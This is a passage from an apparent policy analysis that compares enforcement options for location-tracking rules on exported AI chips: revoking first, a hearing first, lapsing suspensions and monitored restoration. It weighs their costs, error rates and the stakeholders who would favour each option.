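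Revoking first costs half as much as hearing first when 2% of chips are diverted, but five times as much when 0.2% are. Both compromises do fairly well in either case, which helps considerably when nobody knows the true rate. The totals leave out the cost of inspectors, though. They also assume that revocation completely stops the use of a diverted chip, and revoking first looks worse if it doesn't.

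Enforcement officials would have the most reason to favour revoking first, since it gives smugglers no warning and honest operators, not the officials, would bear the losses from mistakes. Nvidia might favour it too if Commerce penalised only slow revocations. If the authority ran the monthly checks described above and revoked every flagged chip for 90 days, honest operators would lose about $48 million a year. That is several times the cost of running a network of landmark servers, for which Avellar and Grunewald cite an estimate of $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year.

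Operators and their customers would generally prefer a hearing first. Some supporters of tracking seem to prefer this too, since Avellar and Grunewald, like CSET, would treat a suspicious reading as a reason to investigate. The chip industry's trade association, which called the tracking mandates "untested", would presumably object even more to automatic revocations based on them. Nvidia's reported private view is that it could build the system, but a feasible system can still have a high error rate. Holding a hearing first works badly if the accused company is smuggling chips, because it could easily empty a warehouse in three months.

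A suspension that ends unless the authority acts by a deadline would suit small operators, who may not survive a long dispute and can't afford to force a decision in court. The UN Ombudsperson's procedure is similar, in that sanctions can end if nobody acts, and a certificate hold already makes such a suspension technically possible. Officials with too few inspectors would dislike the deadline, because each one they missed could reactivate a diverted chip. Starting the countdown only after an inspection, as suggested earlier, would remove that risk but could leave an innocent company waiting for an inspector. A better compromise might let the authority extend the deadline once, with a written reason and compensation for each extra day.

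Restoring chips under monitoring would appeal to large cloud companies, which have compliance staff and may already run Nvidia's tracking software. It would be harder on a company whose customers insist on secrecy, or on one in a country that doesn't admit American inspectors. An innocent operator might also resent paying for the monitoring. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that BIS keep a reserve of chips to swap in while it examines others, and lending operators chips from the same reserve would make inspections of restored chips less disruptive.

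The policies can be combined. The authority could suspend chips for a week if it had some evidence about those particular chips and put the probability of diversion at perhaps 20%. It would then return them to any operator that passed a short-notice inspection. Extending the other suspensions would require showing that diversion was more likely than not, and permanent revocation would require stronger proof still. CSET recommends that regulators begin with a testing period in which companies try different location checks. During that period, the authority could inspect a random sample of flagged chips and revoke none on the strength of a ping alone. It could then replace the invented 1% error rate with a measured one before any operator lost its chips.
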